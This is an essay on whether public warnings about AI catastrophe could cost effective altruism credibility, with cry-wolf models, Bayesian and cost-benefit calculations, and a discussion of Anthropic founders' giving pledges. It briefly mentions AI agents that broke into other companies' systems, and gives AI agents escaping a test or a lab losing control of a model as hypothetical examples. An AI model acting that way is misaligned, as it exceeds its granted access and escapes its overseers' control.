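Grace is using the same rule that justified salting roads at a 20 percent chance of freezing. Roulston and Smith (2004) assign dollar values to the fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers who leave their work for an hour, at $10 each, lose $60, while three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. As many as nine shouts in ten might then be false, but the villagers in the fable gave up after two or three.

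One reader of Grace's post replied that the shepherd and his neighbours have different things at stake. A wolf may be a hundred times as bad for the shepherd as raising an alarm, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours as running up the hill. A twentieth false alarm could still be worth raising for him when it is no longer worth answering for them, and then nobody would come for the twenty-first, even if there were a wolf.

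An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the village loses 1 unit when everyone turns out for an alarm and 100 units when a wolf attacks unopposed. Each false alarm cuts the turnout by 10 percent, and the share of the loss prevented equals the share of villagers who come. After twenty false alarms, the turnout is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the next alarm is real, the villagers save 12 units' worth of sheep but have lost about 9 units by responding to all the alarms. If everyone had kept coming, they would have saved 100 units and lost 21. With full turnout, the village can respond to as many as ninety-nine false alarms before a real one without a net loss, but with the falling turnout the limit is twenty-two.

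Should the boy then wait until he is surer? Roulston and Smith studied this with a model in which fewer people respond if the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. In the simplest version, all forecast probabilities are equally common, precautions cost almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold *t* at which the forecaster starts to warn. The losses that people avoid are then proportional to

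*t* × (1 − *t*²) ÷ 2

which is highest when *t* is about 58 percent. Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather, far higher than the costs and losses alone would justify.

But waiting for a higher probability before issuing a warning hardly helps if the danger is rare. When people are very intolerant of false alarms and forecasters seldom have a high probability to report, choosing the best threshold for warning lowers the expected loss by less than 5 percent, because people respond only to near-certainty and forecasters almost never have it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and waits until it reaches 60 percent may never issue a warning.

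Waiting also preserves trust only if the warner will have better evidence later, which is plausible for AI. People who gave warnings in 2024 had to rely largely on argument, whereas those who do so in 2027 can cite agents that broke into other companies' systems. Another of Grace's readers accepted that saving credibility is a valid reason for silence as long as people overreact to false alarms, but thought it better to persuade them to stop overreacting.

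### Adding malaria nets to the calculation

The fable leaves out the other causes. Suppose a warner is choosing between a loud warning and a quiet one, and that the loud one will also hurt health charities if no catastrophe follows. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, the loud warning does more good than harm if

*p* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *e* is the share of that danger which the extra loudness removes, *L* is the number of lives at stake, and *H* is the number of lives lost because the health charities have less money.

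As an illustration, let *L* be 8 billion, and suppose that a loud warning that fails costs health charities $100 million a year for five years. If they would have saved a life for every $5,000, *H* is 100,000. The annual loss would be about a fifth of what GiveWell's donors other than Coefficient Giving gave in 2025.

| Chance of catastrophe | Lives lost through other causes | Share of the danger that loudness must remove |
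|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 part in 8,900 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 1 part in 890 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 part in 810 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 part in 8 |

For anyone who believes the probability of the danger is 10 percent, or even 1 percent, the harm to work such as providing malaria nets is far too small to justify a quieter warning that works noticeably less well. Someone who puts the probability at one in ten thousand would conclude that the loud warning isn't worth that harm unless it is remarkably effective. People who agree about how much a failed warning would damage reputations may therefore still disagree about toning it down, because they disagree about *p*, the probability of the danger.

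The weak point is *e*, because nobody can measure whether a speech removed one part in 8,900 of a danger. Matthews's earlier complaint about made-up probabilities applies here too. The value of *e* could also be negative, if loud warnings make politicians dismiss the subject or attract ambitious people to build the technology. A larger *L* would then make the loud warning worse.

Harm to later AI warnings probably matters more than harm to malaria nets, because it also involves 8 billion lives. Suppose a failed warning cuts the response to the next one by a tenth, as in the village, and the danger is 10 percent both times. Giving the first warning is still worthwhile unless the next would be more than about eleven times as effective. That could easily happen if people are indifferent to this year's warning and next year's comes during a crisis. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh feared something like this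 in 2023. So even someone who cares only about AI may have a good reason to word warnings carefully.

The calculation also leaves out fairness. A charity that hands out bed nets could lose money over a warning it did not choose to give and a forecast its staff never believed. Those staff would also die in a real catastrophe, so the people giving the warnings can reply that the warnings are for their benefit too, but the staff may reasonably want a say in how often they are given.

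### Saying what you believe

In 2025, Håkon Harnes asked 80,000 Hours whether a plateau in AI would damage its credibility, and two of its staff replied. Chana Messinger expected that many of them would "have to eat non-zero crow", but she still thought the evidence was strong enough to make AI the priority and did not want to obscure that belief to protect their reputation. Arden Koehler agreed that 80,000 Hours' reputation might suffer if progress was slow. She thought slow progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world, and she expected to feel good about having stated their uncertain views when they held them.

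Messinger worried that the choice would mean losing newcomers who might have come to the movement through other causes, and she called that loss "definitely a hit".

Koehler's remark that slow progress would be better for the world is a real consolation for people who fear AI, but less so for people who run malaria charities. In a discussion of Matthews's change of mind, one effective altruist pointed out that bed nets look much less valuable if everyone is about to die. The nets last only about three years, but estimates of their value assume that the children they save will grow up and that some will earn more over forty years of work. If no catastrophe comes, those children do grow up, so the charities would lose trust just when their work is worth most.

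The honesty argument is strongest for an organisation like 80,000 Hours, because its readers come to learn which problems its staff consider most pressing, and it would fail them by withholding its main conclusion. The director of a hen charity has no such duty to share an opinion about AI. Even 80,000 Hours can choose how often to repeat a view, and whether to put it in a headline, without misleading anyone.

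Overstating the risk is dishonest too. A reader of Grace's post took crying wolf to mean warning of an attack you don't believe is coming. On this view, someone who reports a 10 percent chance because they believe it has nothing to be ashamed of if no wolf appears, but calling the attack certain or not mentioning it misleads everyone who relies on them. Deliberately understating the risk could also harm the other causes if it came out. Critics already quote members who wanted to keep extinction risk out of the movement's public image.

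### What Dylan Matthews took back

The credibility gained from being right can spread too. In April 2026 Matthews explained why he had come to trust the people who foresaw transformative AI. In 2015 he had assumed that if AI was such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They weren't, and he now thinks they are worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had supposed.

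Matthews gives some recent forecasts as evidence. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came out of effective altruism and the circles around it, predicted what AI would do in 2025. Matthews judges their predictions very accurate. Their main error was greatly underestimating how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, and when Matthews wrote, spending was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

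All of these forecasts are about how fast AI would advance and how much money would follow, not whether it will kill anyone. Matthews writes that his error was not a failure to adopt one group's exact view of the danger, since the people he met in 2015 disagreed about that and still do. He still doubts some of the wilder forecasts, such as economic growth of 30 percent a year.

How far should a reader go from "right about progress" to "right about danger"? Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reader starts with a 40 percent probability that the forecasters understand both subjects, 30 percent that they understand only AI progress, and 30 percent that they understand neither. Forecasters who understand progress get it right, and those who understand neither have a one in five chance of getting it right by luck. Once the progress forecasts come true, Bayes' rule gives:

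| What the forecasters understand | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and danger | 40% | 53% |
| Progress only | 30% | 39% |
| Neither | 30% | 8% |

Trust in their forecasts of AI progress rises from 70 to 92 percent, while trust in their view of the danger rises only from 40 to 53 percent. The second increase comes entirely from ruling out the possibility that they understand nothing. Any gain in trust in their advice on malaria or hens should usually be smaller still, because those subjects have even less to do with forecasting AI progress.

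A forecasting tournament in 2022 offers a partial check. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, and "superforecasters" with proven records on many subjects. One aim, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to test whether accuracy on short-term questions goes with particular views about long-term risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Their overall scores so far therefore give no reason to prefer either group's view where they disagree about extinction.

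*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a post by henryaj, questions whether foresight about AI deserves credit, since some people from the movement feared the technology and then helped to build it. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent the training method that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer on one model, when many colleagues doubted that it would work. The post compares them to virologists who correctly feared dangerous viruses and may have caused a pandemic by studying them. It concedes that others might have built the same systems anyway. But if AI does serious harm short of extinction, the public may remember the movement for helping to cause it, and being right would then hurt the other causes.

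A reader of Matthews's post made a complaint that applies whether or not the warnings come true. He doubted that AI safety work had changed much, since films like *The Terminator* had spread the idea decades ago and companies want reliable products anyway. He thought effective altruism might have done more good if it had stuck to donations, malaria nets and hen welfare, partly because AI safety had "alienated people" and made the movement lose momentum. Someone who had started out in global health replied that they used to share this worry and had opposed 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI, but after seeing how fast AI advanced, they thought they had been wrong about a lot of that.

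The same person said that effective altruism has a "toxic brand in many places", so it is sometimes best if nobody can attribute a success in AI safety to the movement. This limits how much its reputation can gain from being right. If members hide their connection while they work on AI, the public can't credit the movement when the work succeeds, but a journalist may still uncover the connection when it fails.

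### Money from Anthropic

Another participant in that discussion thought the early interest in AI might end up funding the other causes many times over. The participant argued that most of Anthropic's founders had been deeply involved in effective altruism and the related rationality community, which may be why they took AI seriously enough to start the company. They have promised to give away most of their wealth, and some of it could go to global health and animal welfare.

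The sums are much larger now. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares. The founders have pledged 80 percent of these shares, so the value of the pledge moves with the share price. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. Anthropic then sold shares to the public at $83. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the shares were trading 45 percent above that price on 4 December.

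| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Value of the 80 percent pledge |
|---|---|---|
| October, private price | About $59 | Nearly $80 billion |
| 18 November, offering price | $83 | $112 billion |
| 23 November | $87.64 | About $118 billion |
| 4 December | About $120 | About $162 billion |

One percent of $162 billion would be more than two and a half times what GiveWell raised in 2025 and over three times the $500 million loss assumed in the calculation above.

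However, nobody is obliged to pay it. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, and they may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares. Employees have separately pledged stock worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company will match with more. About half the staff take part, and many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

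Charities are preparing anyway. According to the Associated Press, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investments this year to build a supply chain for cheap mobile phones so that many more people can receive transfers. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, including from moderately wealthy donors. He says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI donors may give faster than earlier donors because they feel more urgency, but he has found few technology executives who gave away nearly everything. Some of the first gifts may also go elsewhere, as the US Treasury Secretary said that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

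Even if the money arrives, it is doubtful that the warnings will have produced it. The founders became rich by building AI that people pay for, and they could have done that while saying much less in public about extinction. Successful warnings might shrink the gift, since Anthropic's shares would probably fall if governments slowed the industry.

The windfall would probably be largest if powerful AI arrives and proves harmless, because the company would have a lot to sell and no disaster to answer for. The extinction warnings would also look most foolish in that case. Health and animal charities could then lose small donors who no longer believe in the movement and gain a few very large ones who made their money from AI. The charities would have more money in total but depend on fewer people, and critics could more easily say that the whole movement belongs to the AI industry.

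### Ways of warning that cost less trust

Several ways of toning down AI warnings, short of staying silent, might limit the damage. One is to state a probability. Woods (2022), in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, imagines a boy who does this. On the first day the villagers come running, see no wolf and call him an alarmist. On the second day some stay in bed. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all.

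Woods blames the villagers, and the arithmetic supports her view. If the boy's 5 percent was correct each time, there was a 90 percent chance of two quiet days, so the villagers had learned almost nothing about his reliability. But the boy did what careful forecasters recommend, and it didn't work. One reader suggested a different moral, that people who think statistically should allow for the fact that most others don't. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), however, found that in a laboratory game, probabilities were better than flat recommendations at getting people to change their usual course, and less prone to the cry-wolf effect.

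People who warn about AI can also separate what is possible from what they expect. "I expect us to survive the next two years, but I think there is one chance in ten that we won't" is harder to misquote than "AI could kill everyone by 2028". The distinction matters for groups too. In a 2025 discussion of AI forecasts, one person observed that surprising predictions get the most attention, so outsiders who saw many dates between 2027 and 2029 would take them for the typical view. Many forecasters at the time expected AGI later, and they might have prevented some of the confusion by publishing their own dates as prominently as the alarming ones.

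Grace proposes collecting a person's or a movement's predictions and scoring them. She accepts that a low-probability warning usually comes to nothing even if it is right, and that listeners can't let an alarmist use that excuse forever. Scoring solves this problem if there are enough predictions. Suppose someone gives 10 percent to each of thirty independent events and none happens. The chance of that is 4 percent if the forecaster's figures were right, but 74 percent if the true figure was 1 percent each. Listeners could then fairly stop trusting the forecaster. Human extinction can happen only once, so the record would have to consist of predictions about smaller events, such as AI agents escaping from a test or a company losing control of a model for a day. Someone with a good record on these would still have to argue that the same skill extends to the largest catastrophes.

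### Deciding in advance what would change your mind

In mid-2025 a writer who goes by Valentine, and who had belonged to the rationality community since 2011, asked its members to agree on a date to reconsider their fear of AI. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that if the situation feels "basically like it does today" in January 2028, people should pause and rethink their focus on doom. The proposal resembles a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell an investor's shares if they fall to a set price, so that the investor can't keep hoping while losing money.

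Valentine believed AI posed a real problem. But he thought the movement had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, with doubtful results and a lot of exhaustion, and that each year catastrophe had seemed imminent. He also foresaw that if the *AI 2027* scenario failed to come true, its supporters could say the publicity had prevented it. He wanted them to work out beforehand how they would tell whether that was so or whether their fears had distorted the forecast.

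Oliver Habryka replied that 2028 was the wrong date. He said most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Someone else predicted that both sides would feel vindicated when 2028 arrived.

Habryka's objection is somewhat weaker now that the AI Futures Project and others have put so much weight on 2027. The problem with Valentine's test in December 2026 is its other condition, "basically like it does today", which he admitted he could not define. AI has already changed so much since he wrote that hardly anyone could claim in 2028 that nothing had happened, so his wording would not require people to reconsider even if all of 2027 passed without serious harm.

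A proposal made to 80,000 Hours when it shifted its focus to AGI has a similar weakness. A commenter wanted the organisation to promise to return to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. This would reassure people in other causes that the change was reversible. The promise is sensible in case AGI arrives later than expected, although investment can fall for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. But it doesn't cover the possibility that AI passes every test and harms nobody.

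A promise for that case would have to concern danger directly. Suppose a warner thinks that once AI surpasses the best human researchers, each year will carry a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. On that view, the chance of five years passing without a catastrophe is about 33 percent. After five such years, an observer who began with even odds between the warner's view and the view that the danger is imaginary should give the warner's view about a 25 percent chance of being right. The warner could publish this rule now, name the event from which the years are counted, and agree to lower their own estimate accordingly. If they later said that safety measures had prevented the disaster, they would at least have to explain why they had not listed those measures as an exception.

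A reader of Woods's parable pointed out that governments already do something like this with terrorism. Officials monitor threats and agree beforehand what each alert level requires, so that raising the level leads to a proportionate response. Similar alert levels for AI would let people give warnings between "all is well" and "we are all going to die".

### The campaigners' objection

Campaigners tend to find this approach too cautious. One of them, writing on the EA Forum in early 2025, asked whether humanity could survive a rogue superintelligence without anyone being accused of crying wolf again. He doubted that strong public support would come from people reading sober, well-reasoned posts, and argued that urgent political action is very hard to get if every message is hedged. He wanted short public statements to sound confident, with the detail available for anyone who wants it. He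 thought that overconfidence would damage credibility only with technical people, and that the public and policymakers are the ones who matter now.

The contributor who had searched for false predictions of catastrophe replied that some accusations were inevitable, but that people warning about AI could make them harder to exploit by admitting uncertainty.

The campaigner has some support from the experiments in which confident advisers kept their influence as long as nobody could check their records. But he was thinking about AI policy, and his division of the audience is worrying for causes such as malaria nets and hen welfare. The general public has barely heard of effective altruism and will not connect it with a failed slogan. The highly educated people who know the movement, and who supply many of its donors and recruits, are much more likely to notice that a warner claimed too much.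 A confident campaign could therefore win votes for AI regulation but harm the other causes.

A warning also probably doesn't need to sound certain to be heard. Jacob Coxon wrote only "could" and Evan Hubinger "more than 10 percent", yet both drew wide attention. A one in ten chance that everyone dies is enough to alarm most people, and people evacuate buildings and ground aircraft without being certain of disaster. A campaigner can be exact about the odds and still be blunt about what governments should do, for example by saying that there is perhaps a 10 percent chance that AI kills us and that no company should be allowed to take that risk.
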